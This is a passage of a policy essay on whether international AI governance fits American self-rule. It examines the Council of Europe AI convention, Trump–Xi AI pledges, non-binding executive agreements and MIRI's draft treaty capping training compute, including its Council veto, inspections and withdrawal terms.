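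These figures are strong evidence against the growth argument as a statement of what Americans want, but much weaker evidence of what they think about the UN. Someone who wants strict rules for AI companies may want Congress to write them and may distrust an international body as much as Bolton does. A fair test would offer people two versions of the same limit, one that Congress can change alone and one that it can change only with other countries' agreement, and would tell them that China accepts only the second.

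Polls also cannot provide consent in the sovereigntists' sense, which comes through elections and representatives. Representatives have to weigh a limit on AI against jobs, taxes and defence and then answer for the choice. Poll respondents risk nothing by answering, and few have thought about what they would give up. A poll can suggest that a government disagrees with its voters, but it cannot authorise a treaty or a refusal.

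### Who decides about frontier AI now

Companies, rather than elected officials, make most of the main decisions about frontier AI in the United States, including how large a model to train, what tests to run and when to release it. One would expect the opposite if the United States keeps the UN out to protect self-rule. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly asked AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported him. That month Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as focused mainly on self-regulation.

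The executive branch can intervene at its discretion. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of one of its models, Mythos. After Amodei's essay, Trump wrote that the danger was a "hoax", that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ, and that his administration already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. An elected president exercises this discretion, but it falls far short of a law that representatives debate, courts apply and companies can read in advance.

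In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York has passed a similar law. Neither law limits the size of a training run. Trump's executive order was meant to discourage state laws of this kind.

Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

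A sovereigntist can say that Congress still has the power to regulate AI, even if it hasn't used it. Congress could pass one of these bills by ordinary majorities next month, without approval from Beijing or Geneva, and a later Congress could repeal it. This is a real advantage of keeping the decision at home. But the second premise of the democratic objection is that voters should be able to replace the people who make the rules they live under, and they cannot vote out the head of an AI company. Private decisions are normal in a market economy as long as the people who bear the risk have some say through the law. While Congress does nothing, refusing international oversight protects the companies' freedom to decide at least as much as the voters'. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is", which for now means leaving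 these decisions largely to the companies.

### The five questions

A sovereigntist has little to object to in the panel and the Dialogue. Their democratic basis in the United States is thin, because Congress did not vote on them before they were created, but they subject states only to discussion. The General Assembly could change their mandates by majority vote, with the United States holding one vote among 193, but it could not give them a power to bind states that it does not have itself.

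Neither body has direct authority over citizens or firms. Executives may attend the Dialogue, and Microsoft and Meta took part in its launch although the US government stayed away. American voters cannot remove members of the panel. That would be a serious fault in a regulator, but it is a minor one in a group of scientists whose conclusions any government may reject. Neither body imposes duties, so a government can leave without penalty.

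Guterres's framework has no text yet, so most of the questions about it have no answer. The crucial phrase is "independent oversight", which could mean only publishing assessments, much as the panel does, or could include the power to forbid a training run. That power would have to be binding, like those in some proposals for an international AI agency, and the whole democratic objection would apply to it. American diplomats could try to have the text limit the overseers to publishing assessments. But by declining to take part, the United States leaves the drafting to others and keeps only the right to reject the result.

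## AI agreements a president can make without the Senate

In the autumn of 2026, while his officials were refusing UN oversight of AI, President Trump reached understandings about AI with President Xi Jinping of China without a vote in Congress. New sovereigntists usually object to foreign officials whom Americans cannot dismiss, but an elected American president can also escape control by committing the country without its legislature. A president could do the same with a European treaty on AI that the Biden administration signed.

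### The Council of Europe's convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The United States is not a member but helped negotiate the convention.

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must act against discrimination, protect privacy and public debate, and give people enough information to contest important decisions made with AI. They must also assess risks and consider whether to ban particular uses, though the convention bans none.

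These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, each government chooses between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The wording was a compromise with American negotiators, who had wanted the convention to cover private companies only if a state opted in. A government announces its choice in a declaration, which it can amend at any time. One president could therefore promise to apply the principles to OpenAI and Google, and the next could decide that voluntary commitments from the companies were enough. The Senate could try to prevent this by attaching a condition to its approval.

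The convention has wide exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, provided that they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so a company could train a frontier model of any size without coming under it.

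A Conference of the Parties, made up of the member governments, monitors the convention. Each government reports to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text, but it cannot inspect companies or punish governments. Each country must set up its own independent body to oversee compliance. A government can leave by giving notice, which takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

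The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The convention had 21 signatories by June, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel and Japan among them. In September, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) described the EU as the first party and Switzerland as still moving towards ratification.

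The United States has signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI but not ratified it, and the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance makes ratification unlikely for now. A country that has signed a treaty should avoid defeating its purpose, but a president can end that duty with a letter, as the Bush administration did in 2002 when John Bolton wrote one about the International Criminal Court.

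A later president might try to join the AI convention without the Senate. In 2013 the Obama administration accepted the Minamata Convention, a binding treaty on mercury pollution, as an executive agreement, reasoning that existing American law already allowed the country to comply. The AI convention's loose duties and its option of "other appropriate measures" would make it easy to argue the same. Joining this way would be open to challenge, since most commentators think a president acting alone can make binding agreements only on matters within the office's own constitutional powers, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims. A new sovereigntist should worry more about this route than about anything the Conference of the Parties could do.

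### Testing two articles for vagueness

The AI convention is as open to Goldsmith's complaint about vagueness as the UN's human rights covenant. Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", including for identifying AI-generated content, but does not specify which measures are adequate. One country could meet this requirement by making chatbots disclose that they are machines, while another could require an invisible watermark in every synthetic image and think the first had done far too little.

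Article 12 is even looser. Governments must take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems and trust in their outputs, and these measures "could include" requirements on quality and security. A country with ordinary product liability law could probably say it already complies.

Both articles are vague, but no international body has the power to turn them into specific duties for the United States. The convention creates no court and doesn't let individuals complain to an international body. Governments settle disputes by negotiation, and the Conference can only recommend an interpretation, which an American government could ignore if it disagreed.

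European governments have more reason for concern. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights said it could consider other international treaties when interpreting the rights it enforces, even treaties the country concerned had not ratified. The court could one day use this approach to give "adequate transparency" a precise meaning. The United States is outside the court's jurisdiction. There, the executive would be the main interpreter of Article 8, and could cite it to support a labelling rule it already wanted or say that it required nothing new.

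### What the American and Chinese presidents agreed

In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was new mainly as a commitment from China, since the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear strategy to keep a human "in the loop".

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

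The two governments announced the results in separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text did not use it. Although this discrepancy is trivial, a similar one over a limit on training would matter.

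The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording is broader and would require human involvement in every decision made by a missile defence system with seconds to respond, which the second might not. A week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

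### Why a political pledge needs no vote

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023) is the fullest study of such promises. Spiro counted Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith among the new sovereigntists, while Oona Hathaway defended delegation as an exercise of sovereignty. Their shared concern is therefore hard to attribute to hostility to international cooperation.

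A non-binding agreement is one that international law does not govern. A state that breaks it may lose trust or face retaliation, but it has violated no legal duty. The Constitution does not mention such agreements, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on who may make them. Their best legal basis is the president's power to conduct diplomacy. A president can announce American policy alone, and on this view, a president who exchanges pledges with Xi Jinping is announcing American policy while Xi announces China's. Presidents have made non-binding agreements on almost any topic, including some on which they could not make a binding agreement alone.

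This seems right for many promises. Few people would want the Senate to vote on an emergency telephone line. As commander-in-chief, the president can already order American forces to keep a human in charge of a weapon, so telling Xi about the order takes little power away from Congress.

A non-binding promise can still lead to rules for companies. In 2015, President Obama pledged to ease sanctions on Iran and to cut emissions under the Paris climate agreement. Neither pledge was binding, and he carried out both with powers Congress had granted in earlier statutes. A president could do something similar with AI. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a president promised Xi Jinping to slow frontier training and found an old statute broad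 enough to enforce the promise, American companies would face a new limit that no current member of Congress had voted for. Courts might strike down the limit, but only after the president had made the promise.

A pledge might also displace state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that an executive agreement on insurance claims from the Nazi period overrode a California statute. That agreement was binding, but Bradley and his co-authors think a court could conceivably extend the reasoning to a non-binding one. An administration already challenging state AI laws could then also argue that California was interfering with the president's understanding with China.

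It is not always clear whether an international commitment is legally binding. The United States regarded the Iran deal as non-binding, while Iran insisted it was binding. Of the more than 800 joint statements and communiqués that Bradley and colleagues collected, 84 per cent contained the word "will" and 46 per cent contained "agreement", though the State Department advises against such language in documents meant to be non-binding.

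### How many agreements there are, and what Congress hears about them

Presidents send the Senate far fewer treaties than they used to. Bill Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about 5. Donald Trump submitted five in total in his first three and a half years. Binding executive agreements are much more common, but they have also declined, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

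Nobody knows how many non-binding agreements exist, because until 2023 no law required the government to keep a list. Bradley and his co-authors gathered more than 3,000 from roughly three decades, partly through Freedom of Information Act requests to 23 agencies. But after they sued, the Defense Department alone identified more than 6,000, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can't Police Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*.

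These totals exaggerate the democratic problem, since many of the agreements deal with technical matters such as sharing research on aircraft de-icing. Yet Bradley and his co-authors found that most of the important agreements made by the three administrations before 2023 were non-binding, including the deal with the Taliban that led to the American withdrawal from Afghanistan.

Reporting was poor even where the law required it. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 told the executive to send Congress every binding executive agreement within 60 days after it took effect, so, as the law website Just Security explained, Congress might learn of an agreement only after it had bound the country. One study used Mexican records to count 1,832 agreements with American authorities between 2000 and 2021. A little over 300 of them involved the US federal government, and Congress had received 67, about a fifth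 of that federal total. American officials may have considered many of the federal agreements non-binding, and so exempt from the reporting requirement.

Congress changed the law in December 2022, and the new rules took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)*. The State Department must now report agreements every month, explain the legal authority for each and publish most of the texts within 120 days. For the first time, the duty also covers some non-binding agreements. These include any that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. They also include any that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee requests in writing, which lets the opposition party demand a text without winning a vote.

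However, the law exempts non-binding agreements that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI could easily fall within that exemption. If it exists only as a conversation between two presidents, there may also be no document to report. The September dialogue and incident channel look more like the commitments Congress wanted to see.

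Compliance has been mediocre. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, reviewed the 311 unclassified agreements that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported nearly a third of them late, and Congress learned of one almost five months after officials had concluded it. The department also missed the publication deadline about half the time. As legal authority for the non-binding agreements, it gave only a blanket statement that the president represents the nation in foreign affairs. The law professor Duncan Hollis, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks reporting has worsened since then.

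Legislators who learn of an agreement soon after the president makes it can criticise it, but they have not consented to it. The Cato Institute suggests withholding money for any agreement that the executive reports late, or requiring a set waiting period after an agreement reaches Congress before it takes effect. The waiting period seems better for a serious commitment on AI, because it would give members time to object before companies had to change their plans.

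### Whether voters can undo a president's promise

One reply is that American voters elect the president, so they can remove one who makes bad promises, and the next president can drop those promises. A non-binding pledge may therefore meet the sovereigntists' standard of renewable consent better than a treaty does. Trump, for example, abandoned the Iran deal in 2018 without seeking approval from Congress or the other parties. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, which he attributes to the political effort of getting a treaty through the Senate. A voter who dislikes an agreement might prefer that it be an executive agreement.

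This reply is strong against the complaint that a pledge binds the country permanently, but weaker in the years before an election. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami this December. Trump is in his second term and cannot run again, so voters cannot punish him for anything he promises there. They can vote against his party, but many other issues will also affect that choice. They also can't judge a promise whose terms neither government has published.

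Congress is in a weak position to stop an agreement that a president makes without the Senate. Majorities in both houses voted against the Iran deal, and it still took effect. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty, but the same number can save an executive agreement by upholding the president's veto of a bill to block it. Congress used to have a simpler check, writing statutes that let one or both houses cancel what the executive did under them, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 1983.

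A successor may also inherit a situation they cannot reverse. Trump's 2020 agreement with the Taliban promised that American forces would leave Afghanistan. Biden was legally free to ignore it, but he said that staying past the deadline would probably have led to attacks on American troops. An AI pledge could have similar effects. If a president persuaded American companies to stop large training runs for a year and China secretly continued, the next president could cancel the pledge immediately but could not recover the lost year of training.

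A pledge can also become binding through the UN Security Council. The Obama administration and its partners took the Iran deal to the Council, which wrote parts of it into a binding resolution. If the Council did the same with an understanding between Trump and Xi, a later American president could not simply withdraw the promise, because China could veto a resolution to end it. A president could then make a commitment without Congress that has the permanence sovereigntists dislike in international bodies.

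A foreign government might not want a promise that a president can make so easily. When George W. Bush proposed a non-binding arms reduction agreement to Vladimir Putin, Putin insisted on a legally binding document, partly to make sure the United States was committed, and the Senate wanted a treaty too. China would have the same reason to ask that any serious limit on AI be a full treaty approved by the Senate. For now, informal pledges may be the way to work toward such a treaty. An American antitrust official told Bradley and his co-authors that non-binding agreements with countries such as China work as "trust-building exercises".

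### The five questions

No elected American body has consented to the European convention. The Senate would normally have to approve it, though a president might try to join without that approval. Trump is the only elected American who consented to the understandings with Xi, who did not win office in a competitive election.

An amendment to the convention needs every party's acceptance, so a majority could not change the United States' duties after it joined. The American declaration about private companies is easier to change, because the executive can send a new one. Either president can reinterpret or abandon what he said in the US–China pledges, and the two can informally agree to something new.

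Neither arrangement applies directly to citizens or firms. The convention leaves each country to write its own rules. A president could enforce the pledges against companies only if a statute allowed it, and a court would examine that statute rather than the pledges.

American courts and Congress could overrule anything the government did at home to carry out the convention. They have much less control over a military understanding, since Congress may never see its terms and judges usually defer to the president on diplomacy. American voters can replace the president at the end of the term but have no vote over officials in Strasbourg or Beijing.

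Leaving either arrangement is easy. The convention has a short notice period and sets no penalty for withdrawing. A president can drop a pledge overnight and lose only some trust, unless the Security Council has adopted it or the country has already given up something it cannot get back.

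## A draft treaty that caps the compute used to train AI

Trump and Xi have published no terms for their understanding on military AI, and either can drop it at any time. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, want the United States and China to accept a far stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles that would cap the compute used in training, put most of the world's AI chips under inspection and ban some AI research, possibly for decades. The researchers call their numbers guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the agreement, but the draft is specific enough to show who would have the power to stop whom.

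### What the draft would ban

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, whereas President Trump uses the word for AI in general. Article I forbids each party to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Because nobody knows which step towards it would be the last safe one, parties must also prevent work that materially advances towards it. Any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

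Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Articles II and IV therefore limit compute:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval and is open to monitoring throughout.
- A run below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

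People could keep using existing models of any size. The agreement's technical staff could also permit bigger training runs for purposes they consider safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

Article V would require each country, within 120 days, to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips into facilities that it declares and opens to monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

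The number 16 comes from the limits on training. At full speed and standard precision, one H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10^16. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in a hundred times as long, or two years. (The authors get the same result by assuming that the chips are busy half the time in a less precise format, which runs twice as fast.) An unmonitored cluster could therefore reach the lower limit in a week but would take impractically long to reach the upper one. Larger clusters are much faster:

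| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

The cap is far below the compute used to train today's largest models. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The largest training runs that year used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the cap. California's law on frontier models applies only above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the cap costs about a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies besides OpenAI and Google. The paper does not treat today's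 models as dangerous in the relevant sense. It sets a low cap because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

A fixed cap also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capability steady, the cap would have to fall just as fast, reaching 10^24 ÷ 3^5, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, after five years. That is less than half the amount the draft initially lets anyone use without permission. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the factor might be as high as 60 a year for developers catching up with the frontier.

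Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many unmonitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research, and would need laws that punish those who do it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the cap effective.

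An American court might strike down a ban on publishing research as unconstitutional. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on it. The ban also raises a democratic problem, because an international committee would decide which topics are prohibited and could change the list. If Congress wrote a criminal statute that automatically followed the list, the committee could make an American's research a crime.

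### Who would decide

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and MIRI says they may remain the only ones. The Council can act only if all its members agree. It appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, approves methods and proposes changes to the limits. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

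The head serves for four years, renewable once, and the Council can recall the head early. Recall also requires consensus, so the United States could not dismiss a head whom China supported. In 2002, by contrast, the United States needed only to win a vote to remove the director of the chemical weapons organisation.

If waiting would create a security risk, the head can act alone and immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip rule or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

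Inspectors have even more power over individual projects. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit all its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, must approve the run in writing. Either inspector can refuse or demand changes without giving a reason. If a run at the cap costs a million dollars, one at 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. An American university that wanted to spend slightly more than that to train a model would need written approval from a Chinese government official.

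The chemical weapons inspectors whom Yoo opposed check what a plant is doing but do not license its production. Under the draft treaty, Chinese inspectors would decide what Americans may do in their own laboratories, and American inspectors would have the same power over Chinese developers. This arrangement is fair between the two governments, but neither country's inspectors would be accountable to the people they inspect.

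The Council alone adopts amendments, even to the main articles, and only its members have to agree. Yet Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that major revisions need substantial support from the parties. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

### One cut in the cap, step by step

Suppose the United States, China and India have all joined. A new training method appears, and the head of the technical body cuts the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. An American company preparing a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP has to stop.

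The United States can end the cut after thirty days by withholding its approval. It may be able to do so sooner, because each Council member has a general veto over the technical body, and MIRI describes emergency changes as taking effect unless the Council objects. But the article itself sets a thirty-day term for such changes and mentions no earlier veto. It also does not stop the head from announcing the same cut again on day thirty-one.

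The veto would belong to the American member of the Council, who would presumably answer to the president. Congress would have no veto of its own. If the president and China both supported the cut, the Council could make it permanent.

Two years later American voters elect a president and a Congress who think the danger was exaggerated and want the old cap back. The American member proposes 10^24 FLOP, and China refuses. China may still believe in the danger, or it may want to hold American companies back or get a concession on something else, but it does not have to explain. The cap stays at 10^23 because the Council cannot act without China, and China could also veto the change if the technical body made it.

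Congress could repeal the American statute that enforces the cap, leaving courts with nothing to enforce, but the United States would be breaking the agreement. Under Article II's definitions, any training run above the cap would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, so China could claim the right to respond with sanctions, sabotage or force.

A veto protects whatever rule is already in place. It protects Americans from a cut that their president opposes, but once a president has accepted a cut, China can veto its reversal. Congress also could not raise the original cap without China's agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol, other governments can outvote the United States, but no single government can stop the others from correcting a mistake.

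India, which has the world's largest electorate, would have much less control at every stage. The cut would bind it on the first day. Its government could raise a concern, and the Council might invite it to attend a meeting but not to vote. After thirty days, the United States and China could make the cut permanent over India's objection. If the Indian parliament later wanted a higher cap, India could send the Council a recommendation, which the Council could ignore.

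The two Council members could also rewrite the main articles and bind India to the new version without asking its parliament to ratify it. Under ordinary treaty law, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. India would need a Chinese inspector's approval for its own medium-sized training runs, although Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their border in 2020.

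The draft allows up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, on 24 hours' notice, but the Council has to approve each one by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites, while India could not.

### Countries that never joined

The draft imposes no formal duties on countries that never join, but it sets out how members should treat them. Members would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make chips. MIRI also suggests trade sanctions and bans on importing AI services from these countries, and wants researchers to risk arrest if they move there to continue prohibited work. Countries that join would get access to monitored computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs.

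Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that any country is building superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" in proportion to the threat, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Force is supposed to be a last resort, and nobody may use it to take territory or change a government. Other members agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. The Council reviews each action, but a ruling against an action by the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

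Refusing to sell chips and bombing a data centre are different kinds of pressure. Hathaway argued that nobody coerced Mexico into a trade agreement, because Mexico had no right to stop its neighbours from trading on better terms. Similarly, no country has a right to buy Nvidia's chips. But bombing a data centre would be an attack, which every country has a right not to suffer, and under international law a treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat of force. Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the UN Charter's right of self-defence against an armed attack, but many lawyers would deny that a training run is one.

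The argument for stopping a country outside the treaty is that its project might kill people elsewhere. But the draft lets the country that wants to strike judge the evidence first, and a government that refused to join because it doubted the danger would have no say in that judgement.

### What leaving would cost

Article XV gives each party the right to leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This wording comes from older arms treaties, but the draft adds new conditions. A country must give twelve months' notice, and during that year it must hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the Council's supervision. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it appears to be developing superintelligence.

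Most arms treaties require much less of a country that wants to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice, and START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, required six. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it was free to build the missile defences the treaty had banned, whereas a country that left the MIRI agreement would lose the means of doing what the agreement had banned. Scher and colleagues admit they did not readily find a precedent for this.

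There is a strong reason to restrict withdrawal from the treaty. A country that kept 10,000 H100s could pass the cap about 28 hours after leaving and reach 10^26 FLOP in four months. A country might also join to build up a chip industry and then leave. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, and UN sanctions did not make it give up its programme.

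In practice, nobody could force the United States to hand over its data centres. The clause would mainly give China a legal argument for retaliating and American leaders a reason not to withdraw. It would matter more to a country that depended on imported chips and could not deter an attack. But voters in either country could no longer realistically take back a decision by leaving the treaty.

Finke proposes a different exit for a similar compute limit. The agreement would end after five years. In the meantime, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limit, and the parties would have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier on four months' notice.

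The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on how fast a rival could catch up. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the limit by then to stay ahead. In a study he cites of 86 international agreements, about 28 per cent had a shorter notice period. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

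He also thinks that governments will change their minds about AI more often than about most subjects, and that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. The fixed term would matter most in the example of the cap. Congress would not need China's permission to end the cut, because the United States could refuse to extend the agreement. Under Finke's plan, the limit continues past the fifth year only if both governments agree to keep it. This is much closer to renewable consent than the MIRI draft, under which the limit continues until both agree to lift it.

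A limit that expires is also riskier if the danger from AI is real. Finke concedes that companies might spend the last years preparing to race as soon as the limit expired, and that reaching a set date is little evidence that AI has become safe. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short. The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether one worries more that a limit will end too soon or that voters will be unable to end it.

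### The authors' defence

The drafters do not claim that their agreement is democratic. They argue mainly that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would be unacceptable. They expect that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might take a couple of years. So the halt has to include everyone, and for the foreseeable future it cannot work without the United States and China. A small Council can act quickly, and a veto gives each member a reason to join.

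This explains why the two countries need vetoes, but not why India should have no vote. A larger assembly could approve permanent changes while the head kept the power to act for thirty days. Scher and colleagues say that the Council could expand and that its membership would be negotiated, so they may not disagree.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a wartime alliance. Churchill, a lifelong opponent of communism, allied with Stalin against Hitler, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. Members of such alliances sacrificed a great deal, and the alliances ended when the threat did. The comparison makes it easier to believe that rivals might cooperate, but it is less helpful on self-rule, because Stalin could not veto American tank production and no Soviet inspector had to approve a Detroit factory's output. The MIRI agreement also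 has no end date, and MIRI acknowledges that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than an invading army.

The drafters' best reply to the democratic objection is that the treaty could leave voters with more control over their future, even though it takes one decision away from them. They accept that chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers could help an authoritarian government. But if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight. American voters cannot dismiss those people either, and the treaty would keep anyone from having such power. The argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and Congress will not act. If Congress would pass a strict law of its own, the treaty should be compared with that law, and its advantage is then that it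 also restrains China.

### Whether China would cheat

Ten months before the draft appeared, McBride and Thierer (2025) argued in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Keegan McBride is at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer is at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. They think that governments cheat when their security is at stake, and they expect that the United States would keep its promises while its rivals used the time to catch up or overtake it. They also doubt that anyone could check compliance, since inspectors would need access to models, data and code that companies and governments would refuse to share.

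Apart from the democratic objection, the same treaty text could restrict a democracy more than an autocracy. An American company that broke the cap would have to worry about courts, reporters and its own employees, while a secret Chinese state project would have less to fear at home.

History partly supports McBride and Thierer. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large weapons programme anyway, as President Yeltsin later admitted. But that treaty has no inspectors, while Scher and colleagues propose inspections rather than asking the United States to trust China. Inspectors would look first for chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Investigators could start from sales records and electricity use, and a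 whistleblower could claim asylum abroad.

Verification works better against large secret projects than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies can probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. But 1,000 chips could break the cap in twelve days. They would need more than three years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a cheat could pass the legal limit undetected far more easily than it could match the frontier models of 2025. Verification is therefore a good answer to the fear that China would secretly race ahead at full scale, but a poor answer to the fear that it would break the cap by a modest amount. A modest breach would matter more if secret research had made training more efficient.

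The doubt about access is harder to answer. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that checking AI development in data centres appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose hardware in data centres and analyse the evidence in a shared facility that both sides had checked, without revealing secrets. That would meet much of the objection, but the system does not exist yet. Until it does, the draft relies on inspectors at the site. The draft also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments. An American company could reasonably fear that its training code would reach the Chinese government, even though the draft bars inspectors from carrying data away.

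China could use its veto on the Council to block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in China. The United States would then have to depend on routine monitoring, spies and whistleblowers. Removing the veto would make cheating harder, but it would also let an international body send inspectors into American sites over the president's objection.

### What redrafting could fix

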